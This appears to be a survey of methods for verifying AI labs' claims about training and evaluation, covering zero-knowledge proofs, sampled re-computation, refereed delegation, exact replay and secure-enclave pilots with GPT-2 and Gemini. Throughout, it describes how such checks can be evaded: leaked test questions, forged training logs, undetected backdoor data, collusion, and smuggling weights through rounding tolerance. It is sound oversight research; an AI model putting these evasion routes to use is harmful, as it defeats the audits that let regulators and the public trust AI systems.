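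A frontier training run takes millions of steps on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. At VeriLoRA's slowest speed, a million adapter steps on a 13-billion-parameter model would take one processor almost eight years. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of a frontier run by about 500,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

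zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving nothing about training. Its proof takes the same time however long the lab trained, because it covers only the finished model's score. That suits a claim about what a model can do, but it can't show that a lab stayed below a limit on computing power or left certain data out.

### Proving a sample of the steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only a random sample of the computations in a training run. Before training, the lab commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of the procedure. During training, it publishes commitments to intermediate results at every step. An auditor later picks a step and some random entries in its results, and the lab proves in zero knowledge that it computed those entries correctly. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is about 1 in 10²⁰ at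 most.

That figure applies within a single step. If a lab falsified 1% of its training steps, an auditor who checked 100 steps at random would have a 37% chance of missing all the falsified ones. A few falsified steps would hardly affect the accuracy of a claim about total computing power, but they could be enough to train on a small set of forbidden data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and could be ready for a first demonstration in about 36 months. They list 13 unsolved problems, of which proving the backward pass is the riskiest. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

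The scheme also needs evidence from outside the lab, because a lab that makes all the commitments itself can invent a run that never happened and commit to consistent numbers for it. The auditor therefore installs a passive device that records traffic between the computers, and the lab's proofs have to match that record. Correctness then depends on whoever controls the device, since an auditor who lets the lab tamper with it can help the lab pass off an invented run as real. Network cards that sign their own records would be easier to install, but then everyone would have to trust the cards' maker and its software.

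### Setup ceremonies

Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that proofs still require trust, which shifts to the cryptography and to whatever ties the proof to the right model and data.

Some proof systems require trust in the people who set them up. Groth16 and systems based on KZG commitments, both popular because their proofs are short, rely on public parameters generated from a secret random number. Anyone who knows this number can forge a proof of a false statement, and the forgery looks like any other proof. In a setup ceremony, each participant in turn multiplies a secret number of their own into the parameters and then deletes it. The final secret is the product of all these numbers, so recovering it requires every participant's number, and forgery is infeasible if at least one participant actually deletes theirs.

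This is a one-honest assumption, and its strength depends on who takes part. The cryptocurrency Zcash held its first ceremony in 2016 with six participants. Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 collected more than 140,000 contributions, so it is hard to imagine that all the participants colluded. Any system that uses KZG can reuse such a ceremony. Groth16 needs a new ceremony for each computation, in practice for each model design, and few people outside the lab and its auditor may bother to take part. An evaluator who takes part and deletes its number doesn't have to trust the others, but the public still has to trust that at least one participant deleted its number.

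Labs can also choose a proof system that needs no ceremony. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes one for a DeepSeek model. Xia and colleagues proved the same part of a transformer with different commitments. A hash-based commitment, which needs no ceremony, made the proof about seven times as large, at 6.6 megabytes, but made both proving and checking faster. If avoiding a ceremony makes the proof only a few megabytes larger, a regulator or a rival state has little reason to rely on one in which it took no part.

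### Where the data came from, and which model customers get

A commitment fixes the data but cannot show where they came from or whether anything is missing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, in which a lab commits to its training data and final weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or weights, such as whether the data contain a certain copyrighted book. However, the lab could first train a model on the book, then start the proven training run from that model's weights. The book would not be in the committed data, so the lab could truthfully prove that it is absent. To prevent this, the proof would have to begin from weights that outsiders can recognize as random, for example because the lab generated them from a public number. Proofs of fine-tuning do not solve the problem because they do not cover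 how the original model was trained.

A proof about one training run cannot rule out a second run that the lab keeps secret. Verifying a limit on a lab's total computing power therefore also requires a way to account for its chips.

The verifier also needs to know what procedure the lab claims to have followed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually make the procedure public, although it is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep it private by showing the auditor only a cryptographic commitment to it. The auditor then learns only that the lab followed some fixed procedure, plus any separate claims the lab proves about it.

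The lab may also sell customers a different model from the one in its proofs, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. They suggest closing it with attestation from the production machines or with a chained record of every question and answer. Attestation would again require trust in a chip maker. Alternatively, the lab could attach a proof to each answer, and the customer would check that the commitment in the proof matches the one the lab announced for the model, as in *NanoZK* (2026). At DeepProve's speeds this would be very expensive for a popular service, though proving a random sample of answers would cost less.

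Most proof systems work on a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, so even an honest lab's proof covers a slightly different model from the one it sells. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, the rounding introduces relative errors of up to one part in a thousand. Errors of that size could change the result for a model that scores close to a pass mark.

### A valid proof of a leaked test

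A lab must commit to its weights before it sees the test questions. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor chooses the type of score, the lab commits, and only then does the auditor choose the test text. Suppose someone at the auditor sends the lab the questions a month early. The lab trains the model on the answers, commits to the new weights, officially receives the questions and proves its score. The commitment and the proof are both valid, but the score doesn't measure the model's ability.

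A partial leak also inflates the score. If a model can answer 60% of the questions, and the lab learns 300 out of 1,000 in advance, its expected score rises to 72%. To break the scheme, the lab needs to collude with just one person who has access to the questions. An outsider who checks the proof will find nothing wrong, and may trust the score more than if there had been no proof.

Threat models in this field tend to exclude collusion between the verifier and the lab. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure and reports the outcome correctly, though it may try to learn the weights. Scaramuzza and colleagues assume that the verifier has no incentive to forge proofs, but an evaluator that depends on the lab for its next contract might have such an incentive.

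Questions can also leak without any dishonesty. The lab sees the questions in every test, so an evaluator who reuses them for the next model has in effect leaked them. Writing new questions after the lab commits prevents both kinds of leak, but it does not stop a friendly evaluator from writing easy ones. Gabbay (2026) notes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that a proof that a model meets a specification does not show that the specification is the right one.

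Grading can be another weak point, because some tests need human judges or physical experiments to score the answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved in a standard idealized model of cryptography that no zero-knowledge proof system can cover every computation that relies on such outside sources. They also showed that these proofs are possible if the source signs each of its responses. Such a proof shows only that the lab used the signed grades, so a bribed judge can still turn a bad score into a good one.

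### Checking a score with twenty evaluations

One of the schemes in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses a public generator to produce the test questions from a random number, such as the result of a future lottery. Nobody can leak the questions before the draw, because nobody knows them yet. After the draw, the lab and any number of auditors can produce the same questions.

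These interactive proofs are mainly meant to save auditors work. Suppose a lab claims that 10% of its model's answers are harmful. An auditor might want to accept the claim if it is within 1 percentage point of the true rate and reject it if it is off by more than 6. The gap between these margins is 5 percentage points, or g = 0.05. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so measuring a rate this precisely takes about 1/g² evaluations, or 400. In Couteau and colleagues' scheme, the lab does these 400, and each auditor does only about 1/g, or 20. Both numbers leave out constant factors, which depend on how certain the auditor wants to be.

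In the simplest version, the lab sends its 400 grades. The auditor checks that they average to the claimed rate, then evaluates a random sample of the answers itself. To shift the average by 5 percentage points, the lab must falsify at least 5% of the grades. Twenty random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one false grade, and 60 have a 95% chance. Couteau and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, no scheme of this type can work with fewer evaluations. Their main protocol needs the same number but lets the lab send much less data.

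All auditors check the same public set, so a corrupt auditor cannot spoil another's check. When several auditors approve the result, the public needs only one of them to be honest, provided an honest auditor would be free to announce a failure.

The scheme assumes that, before the draw, the lab has fixed the model and both sides have fixed the generator and the grading rule. Neither side alone may choose the random number. If the lab could choose it, the lab might try a thousand numbers and keep the one that produced the most flattering set of questions. With a true rate of 10%, the best of a thousand sets of 400 questions would typically show a rate between 5% and 6%. An auditor who secretly serves the lab could do the same. Couteau and colleagues suggest using a lottery because anyone who could rig one would have more profitable uses for that ability.

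Each auditor must also not reveal which grades it will check until the lab has sent all the grades. If an auditor reveals its 20 choices in advance, the lab can grade those honestly and invent the other 380.

The scheme doesn't cover a lab that swaps the model after seeing the questions, a problem Couteau and colleagues leave to future work. A commitment and zero-knowledge proofs could help, and the lab would have to prove only the answers that an auditor checks. At Liang and colleagues' speed of 131 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, proving 20 answers would take about 44 minutes, compared with almost 15 hours for all 400.

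The number of evaluations needed rises quickly if the lab and the auditor grade differently, as people often do when they judge whether an answer is harmful. The scheme works only if the average disagreement is less than half the gap. If the gap is 5 percentage points and the average disagreement is 2 points, the lab would need about 10,000 evaluations and each auditor about 500, again up to constants.

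The result also applies only to the generated questions. An auditor who wants questions from real users has to collect all 400 itself, although it still evaluates only about 20. If several auditors shared one collection, they would all have to trust whoever gathered it. Any difference between the generated questions and real ones adds to the possible error, most of all for small groups. If the generated questions differ from real ones by 1% (in total variation distance) and a group accounts for 5% of them, the model's true failure rate for that group could differ from the measured rate by as much as 20 percentage points.

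## Re-running the computation to check it

A verifier can also check a computation by doing it again. Repeating a fine-tuning step takes about as long as the original step, and far less time than proving that the step was done correctly. The verifier can save more time by repeating only a random sample of the steps. But whoever repeats the work normally has to see the weights and the data.

### Checking a random sample

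The prover keeps a log of its work and commits to each entry as it goes. When customers use a model, the log holds their inputs and the model's outputs. During training, it holds the data, in order, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and anything else needed to resume from that point. Later, the verifier picks entries at random, recomputes them and compares the results with the log.

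If a fraction p of the entries are false, k random checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the verifier finds at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records.

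The computation needed for the check hardly depends on the size of the log, so it stays small even for a very busy service. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates it for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Recomputing 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to serve a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. About three server processors could do it in a day, or about thirty if they had to emulate the arithmetic of a graphics chip.

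Even 0.1% of OpenRouter's daily traffic is two billion tokens. A prover that falsified only one record in a million would escape 3,200 random checks 99.7% of the time. Random checks, like proofs of randomly sampled training steps, are weak when a single forbidden job is enough to cause harm.

The verifier can sample only from what the prover has logged, so Cankaya and colleagues combine the checks with devices that record all traffic in and out of a data center. As in Couteau and colleagues' scheme, the check also fails if anyone reveals the verifier's choices before the prover has committed to the whole log.

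*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is a design for checking companies that fine-tune models for clients. It chooses which steps to check using a public beacon, a series of random numbers that several organizations produce together. They publish the number only after the company has sealed its log, but they could predict it if enough of them colluded. In the prototype, the auditor's own computer drew the numbers instead. The threat model excludes collusion between the company and the auditor, who could agree to check only steps the company ran honestly.

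### Two workers and a weak referee

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum presented a method, now called refereed delegation, that can catch even a single false step. A client gives the same computation to two or more workers, and a referee settles any disagreement. The client can be the referee, even if its own computer is far too weak to run the whole computation.

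Suppose the computation has a million steps, and workers A and B report different results. Each has committed to the state of its computation after every step. The referee asks both for their commitments at the halfway point. If these match, it repeats the search in the second half, and if not, in the first half. After about 20 such questions, the referee has found a single step that A and B began in the same state and ended in different ones. It runs that step itself to see who is wrong.

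An honest worker wins every such dispute, so the client gets the right answer if at least one worker is honest. A majority vote among five workers fails if three agree on a false answer, but refereed delegation works even if four do.

If all the workers give the same false answer, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method also fails if every worker gives a different false answer, because the referee then exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining worker's answer.

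*Verde* adapts refereed delegation to neural networks, whose state can take up many gigabytes. Computing a commitment for a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, too long to do after every training step. The workers therefore save only a few checkpoints at first, which might mean one every 400 steps in a run of 8,000. If they disagree, they repeat the 400 steps where they first diverged and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps where these new checkpoints first differ and save one after each step. This finds the disputed step after repeating about 5% of the run.

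A training step is still a lot of work for a weak referee, so the workers break it into operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Each worker sends a list of hashes that identify every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ. If the workers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the model's design. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a value that both have already accepted. The referee recomputes the operation only if they disagree about its output. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

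The referee could side with a liar, but anyone who has the inputs to the disputed operation can recompute it. A corrupt referee is therefore less dangerous to the public if the workers can publish those inputs, though doing so may reveal some of the weights.

Adding workers makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also makes a leak more likely because each worker holds the weights and the data. Repeating a run on several vendors' enclaves involves the same tradeoff.

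### Checking how a lab trained a model

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a training log as evidence that someone had trained a model. The log records intermediate weights, the data used to produce each set, and the training settings. A verifier retrains selected stretches, usually those where the weights changed most, and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Other researchers later showed that they could fake logs that passed. Arun and colleagues conclude that such methods may be suitable only for low-stakes tasks.

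Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to repair the method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Some fakes rely on convenient starting weights or specially arranged data, so the revised method requires the lab to derive both its starting weights and the order of its data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single item changes both, which makes it very hard to work backward from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset.

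They also found a way to test whether a checkpoint is genuine. A language model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. A verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the lab says came just before it. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, a 1% sample exposed invented checkpoints and stretches in which the lab had left out as little as 5% of the data. The tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the training run.

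Extra data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. Retraining the part of the run where the data was added would reveal it, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount added in a few places would probably escape detection. Their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or data that plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that certain inputs trigger. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which much of the data is generated only during training.

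If an auditor checks ten random steps of a 200-step run, the chance of catching a false step is 5% if there is one and 41% if there are ten. To find false steps with fewer checks, Xia and colleagues concentrated on steps with unusual changes in the model's error or its weights. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, these included 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. With a smaller model, targeting cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of falsified learning rate, but raised it by 38% for skipped steps. A company that knows which changes the auditor looks for can choose a kind of cheating that doesn't produce them.

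In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), an auditor repeats the whole training run, but only when a client suspects cheating. If the auditor gets a different model, the auditor and trainer search for the point where their runs diverged, as in refereed delegation. A judge can then repeat a short part of the training and penalize the trainer for cheating or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer that doesn't answer in time fails the audit. The client can hire several auditors, only one of which has to be honest. But a well-made backdoor gives the client no reason for suspicion, so a regulator would do better to order some audits at random.

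| Method | Who must collude to pass off a false result | Who can leak the secrets alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks by one auditor | The prover and the auditor | The auditor |
| Refereed delegation, honest referee | All the workers | Any worker |
| Optimistic training, honest judge | The trainer and every auditor | Any auditor |

### Rounding errors as an excuse

These methods compare two results, but honest parties can run the same model on the same input and get slightly different numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among many parallel units, and the split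 depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in a batch.

In refereed delegation, such differences would make two honest workers disagree, and the referee might rule against one because of the chip it used. In random checks, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, so a cheat can blame the hardware or hide messages in the choice of output tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past existing checks. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

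Arun and colleagues remove the differences by making every chip add in the same order. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, this made a model with 1 billion parameters 58% slower to run and 67% slower to train. A model with 8 billion parameters was 98% slower to run and 126% slower to fine-tune. Their software handled only one chip at a time. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues have since released a model with all its data and checkpoints (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). Anyone can reproduce every operation of its training exactly on different kinds of ordinary hardware.

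Srivastava and colleagues let the trainer and auditor use different types of chip, but have the trainer record which way it rounded certain numbers so that the auditor can round them the same way. They tested this on two models, the larger with 117 million parameters, and for each model, three types of NVIDIA chip produced identical results. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the larger model required about 20 megabytes of rounding records per step. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step.

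Cankaya showed that a lab can often keep its usual software and speed. The lab only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. When all these stayed the same, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards from different cloud companies. A100 and H100 chips gave different results, but the H100 and the newer H200 gave identical results.

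The verifier can use a different type of chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya did the same for all the operations in a 4-billion-parameter language model. In one test on a 4,000-token input, Cankaya's program matched all 71 million values it compared in an attention block, the part of a layer that relates tokens to each other. It failed for some very short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's software used a secret routine and 38% of the values in one operation came out differently.

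With exact replay, rounding can't explain a mismatch, so either the lab's record is wrong or someone has made a mistake. But a match doesn't prove that the lab reported everything. When a model read inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, adding other requests to the batch no longer changed the numbers for the first one, so a lab could add unreported requests without being noticed. Cankaya suggests that rules could require software in which the size of the batch always affects the numbers.

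Some software also adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which nobody can replay exactly. Cankaya found this only in certain compressed models, but it is more common in training software. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *OVIG* (2026) considers exact replay difficult in training software built for speed, and instead accepts small differences between chips. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Cankaya notes that frontier labs already prefer replayable methods because these methods make training more stable. The excuse that a computation can't be replayed exactly is therefore already weak for a lab that only runs a model, but a lab training one on thousands of chips might still use it.

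### Who could re-run a frontier model

Refereed delegation and optimistic training both require someone else to repeat the entire run. For a training run that cost $100 million, a second worker would have to spend about another $100 million. Choi and colleagues note that a government that re-ran everything would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Random checks need much less computing, but a verifier that retrains part of a run still needs machines that can handle the model. Choi and colleagues worry that a lab may use chips that nobody else can buy. They suggest that the verifier ask the lab to repeat a chosen part of the run on the lab's own machines, saving checkpoints more often, until the segments between checkpoints are small enough for the verifier to check. The verifier would then need less hardware, but it would still see the weights and data.

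Few organizations have enough chips to repeat a frontier run, and most of them are competing labs, cloud companies or states. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that two competing providers could audit each other. A rival's audit is more credible because rivals have little reason to help each other pass off a false claim, but rivals also have the most to gain from copying each other's models. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a lab with a secret model can use only auditors it is willing to show the weights.

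A cloud company is less likely to want a competing model, but it may already host the lab. Arun and colleagues warn against using workers in the same data center. If both workers in a refereed computation rent machines from one company, that company could alter both results by itself.

Each of two rival states would want to keep its models off the other's computers. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they run the checks on a neutral cluster that both trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this approach still requires research and development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a facility "a tall order". Exact replay on ordinary processors could make it easier to build. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of these processors would be enough for random checks of how a lab uses its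 models, so the two states would not have to agree on a supply of advanced AI chips. They would still have to prevent leaks from the building.

### Paying someone to find nothing

If cheating is rare, a checker who skips the work will usually still give the right verdict. Suppose a check costs c, the checker earns a reward R only for exposing a cheat, and a fraction q of jobs are false. Checking pays only if qR is greater than c. If a check costs $100,000 and one job in a thousand is false, the reward has to exceed $100 million. As checks deter more cheating, the checker earns less from them. With a reward of $10 million, checking loses money when fewer than 1% of jobs are false, so a prover can cheat at about that rate without giving anyone a financial reason to check.

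A client could instead pay for every check, whatever the outcome, but it would then need to know that the checker did the work. One way to test this is to plant errors. TrueBit, a system for checking computations on a blockchain, was designed to make workers occasionally submit a false answer and to pay a jackpot to whoever reported it. A regulator could add a few false records to the log that an auditor receives, and refuse to pay if the auditor passes them. This works only if nobody tells the auditor which records are false.

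In refereed delegation, a lazy worker could wait for the other's answer and copy it. The client can prevent this by having each worker commit to its answer, together with its own name, before either reveals anything. But the workers can still agree in private to do the job once and share the result, which nearly halves their costs. They can do this without wanting to give a false answer, and the client still receives two correct ones. The worker that does the job then knows nobody is checking it. Arun and colleagues say that workers will need payment both for the original computation and for taking part in disputes, but they leave the details to future work. Contracts that reward a worker for betraying the other could make private deals riskier.

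A rival lab or state needs less incentive to check the computation, because it benefits from exposing a cheat. It also has a motive to raise false alarms, but exact replay makes these easier to refute because any third party with access to the record can repeat the disputed step. A hired auditor has neither motive and may lose a customer if it finds a problem.

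## Running the test inside protected chips

Anyone who re-runs a lab's computation normally sees the weights and the data. With an enclave, the lab and the evaluator send their secrets to a machine whose owner is not supposed to be able to read them. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, whereas secure multi-party computation (MPC) can take minutes or hours to produce one token from a large model. But with an enclave, everyone has to trust the company that made the chip.

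### From the factory to the result

The main enclave systems for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that shares real hardware with others.

During manufacture, the maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The host owns the chip but should not be able to extract the private key.

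When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A host that copies the memory or the disk should therefore get only data it cannot read.

The enclave loads its software in layers, from firmware (the built-in code that starts the machine) to the program that runs the test. Each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it. This hash, called a measurement, is a short fingerprint that would change if even one bit of the software changed. The chip signs the list of measurements to produce the attestation.

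The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The lab and the evaluator use this key to set up encrypted connections that only this enclave can read. Without the key, a host could show them a genuine attestation from one machine and connect them to another.

Before sending anything secret, each side checks the chip's signature against the maker's certificate, and the measurements against those of the software it agreed to. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number it chose for this test, because otherwise the host could present an old attestation. If everything matches, the lab sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions. The program runs the test, delivers the result to one side or both, as agreed, and shuts down. The chip then destroys the memory key.

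Unlike MPC, an enclave leaves no shares for dishonest parties to combine years later, so a host and a chip maker would have to start colluding before the test ended. A host could still record the encrypted weights as they arrived and wait for a quantum computer that could decrypt them. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues would be vulnerable to this attack, but they note that real systems could use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

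### Checking what the software does

A measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the software allows remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the program. Enclaves therefore use a stripped-down operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and with tight limits on outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model under test tampered with the software testing it. But a measurement taken when the software loads cannot detect later changes, so the enclave would have to keep measuring the software during the test.

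The lab and the evaluator also need to know which source code produced the software they measured. Reproducible builds let them check, because anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, and so the same measurement. If someone has substituted different software, one honest person can expose the switch by rebuilding from the public source and publishing the mismatch. This is a mild one-honest assumption, since anyone can volunteer. But somebody still has to read the source code to find out whether it leaks secrets.

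The measurement must also cover everything that affects the program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to run harmful code while the attestation still looked correct. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them high severity.

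Only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor. Trask and colleagues argue that relying on Intel or AMD for these layers doesn't require trusting anyone new, because the same company already vouches for the chip's signature. The chip also ties the firmware version to its signing key, so a host can't hide that it is running an old version with known flaws. Every customer gets the same firmware, so a host acting alone can't prepare a special version for one victim, but the maker could sign one for a host it was helping.

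### When the code is secret too

In the textbook example of a joint computation, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can both read the short program that compares the balances, then send their balances to an enclave that runs it. An AI test is harder because the code itself may contain trade secrets. The lab may not want to show how it runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to show how it analyzes the answers.

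Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none that can send data over a network. Each side can also supply a mock version of its model or questions to help the two sides fit their code together. PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange and runs code only after both sides approve it.

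The approved list does not stop the evaluator's hidden code from leaking secrets through the result. If the evaluator receives a large results file, the code could copy some of the weights into it. A single score can hold only a few bytes, so the lab has a reason to insist on a short result.

### Who could defeat the enclave

The host and the chip maker would have to collude to break Trask and colleagues' scheme. A dishonest maker could certify a fake chip, but it would need the host, which controls where the data goes, to send the lab's and the evaluator's secrets to that chip. The host cannot produce a genuine chip's signature on its own. Together they could pass off an ordinary machine as an enclave, read everything and return any score they liked.

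The table lists the breaking coalitions, along with ways to cheat that leave the enclave intact.

| Guarantee | Who can defeat it by breaking the enclave | Who can defeat it without breaking the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secret | Host and chip maker | The evaluator, if the approved code lets too much out |
| The questions stay secret | Host and chip maker | The lab, if its hidden code can send data out |
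| The evaluator gets a true score | Host and chip maker | The lab, by loading a different model from the one it sells |
| The public gets a true score | Host and chip maker | The lab and the evaluator, by agreeing on easy questions |

A machine for testing large models usually contains a processor from Intel or AMD and a graphics chip from NVIDIA. Having two makers does not make the secrets safer, because the weights and questions are unencrypted inside both chips and a dishonest host needs help from only one maker to read them.

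A chip maker that helped one host would risk losing every customer who buys its chips for this protection, which is a good reason to expect makers to refuse. But chip makers, cloud companies and labs have commercial ties that could give them reasons to help each other. The assumption also requires that the host and the maker be different companies, and that the lab and the evaluator check the maker's signature themselves. None of the three trials described next met both conditions.

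### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested the procedure with OpenMined, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used public material instead of real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The test ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.

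Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Sending the data to the enclave, running the model and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. Those 71 seconds are a poor guide to the speed of a real test, which would use a far larger model and thousands of questions. The other 27 minutes are a better guide, because people need time to read and approve code however fast the chips are. The total excludes time for the legal agreements that two organizations would want before exchanging real secrets.

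The institute's staff could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a lab would not accept if its design were secret. Participants also found the process too technical and suggested a simple sign of security, like the lock icon in a web browser. An icon would save time, but evaluators who relied on it would have to trust whoever wrote the software that displays it.

The lab, the evaluator and the host were separate organizations, but the participants used attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the enclave. Since Microsoft was also the host, it could in principle have approved a machine that did not protect the data. The institute could have avoided this by running its own attestation service, which anyone can do.

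### The 2026 tests of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one with questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out that the 2024 trial did not protect real secrets on both sides. In the 2026 tests, both sides had real secrets to protect.

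AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test, and no model had processed them before. They covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's questions were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in that country. The machine had an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, and AVERI encrypted its questions before sending them.

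The evaluators' questions were on a machine owned by Google, the company with the most obvious reason to want them. Google could not have read them simply by copying the machine's memory. But Google vouched for the enclave through its own services, so if it were dishonest, it could in principle have approved a machine with no working enclave and read the questions on its own, without help from Intel or NVIDIA.

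The operating system, Google's Confidential Space, also required trust in Google. The source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But no outsider can reproduce a particular build, because doing so requires Google's private signing keys.

Some of the code that ran Gemini was secret too. Trask and colleagues had wanted to use only open-source components, which the evaluators could inspect or put on the approved list, but decided that replacing Google's own code would take too much work for this project. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup. The program that served the model communicated through a channel that works only within one machine, which makes it harder for data to get out by accident. AVERI still had to trust Google that the unseen code had no other way to send or store the questions.

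The weights were at much less risk because they stayed on Google's own machines, so the enclave had to protect them only from the evaluators. The test was safer for Google than handing the weights to AVERI, and Google gave up no more control than it usually does when it runs the model in its own cloud.

Nothing suggests that Google read the questions. The setup also protects well against the most common problem, an honest lab accidentally saving test questions and later training on them. But it gives much weaker assurance against a lab willing to cheat. Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the questions, which is true only if Google's attestation services, operating system and secret code all work as Google describes.

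CENSUS, a security company, examined the same type of machine in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*. It found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but that users had to trust services run by the vendors and could not see the source code of some firmware they could measure. Some of the pilot's weaknesses therefore come from the platform and would affect other labs that used it.

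Trask and colleagues plan to revisit the secret code and Google's role in checking the attestation. They also want to hide the model's architecture from evaluators and to spread tests over many machines, because the largest models do not fit on one. They do not propose moving the test to a host the lab does not own.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them outside the enclave, so a signed attestation would not stop a dishonest evaluator from changing the grades. Trask and colleagues published no scores from the test. If a later test of this kind produces a published score, the public will have to trust the evaluator's grades as well as the enclave.

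### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system that would let customers check that they are using the model an auditor tested. First, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the program that will grade the answers. The lab then sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the questions and grading program. The enclave runs the model and the grading program in a sandbox, which prevents them from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program.

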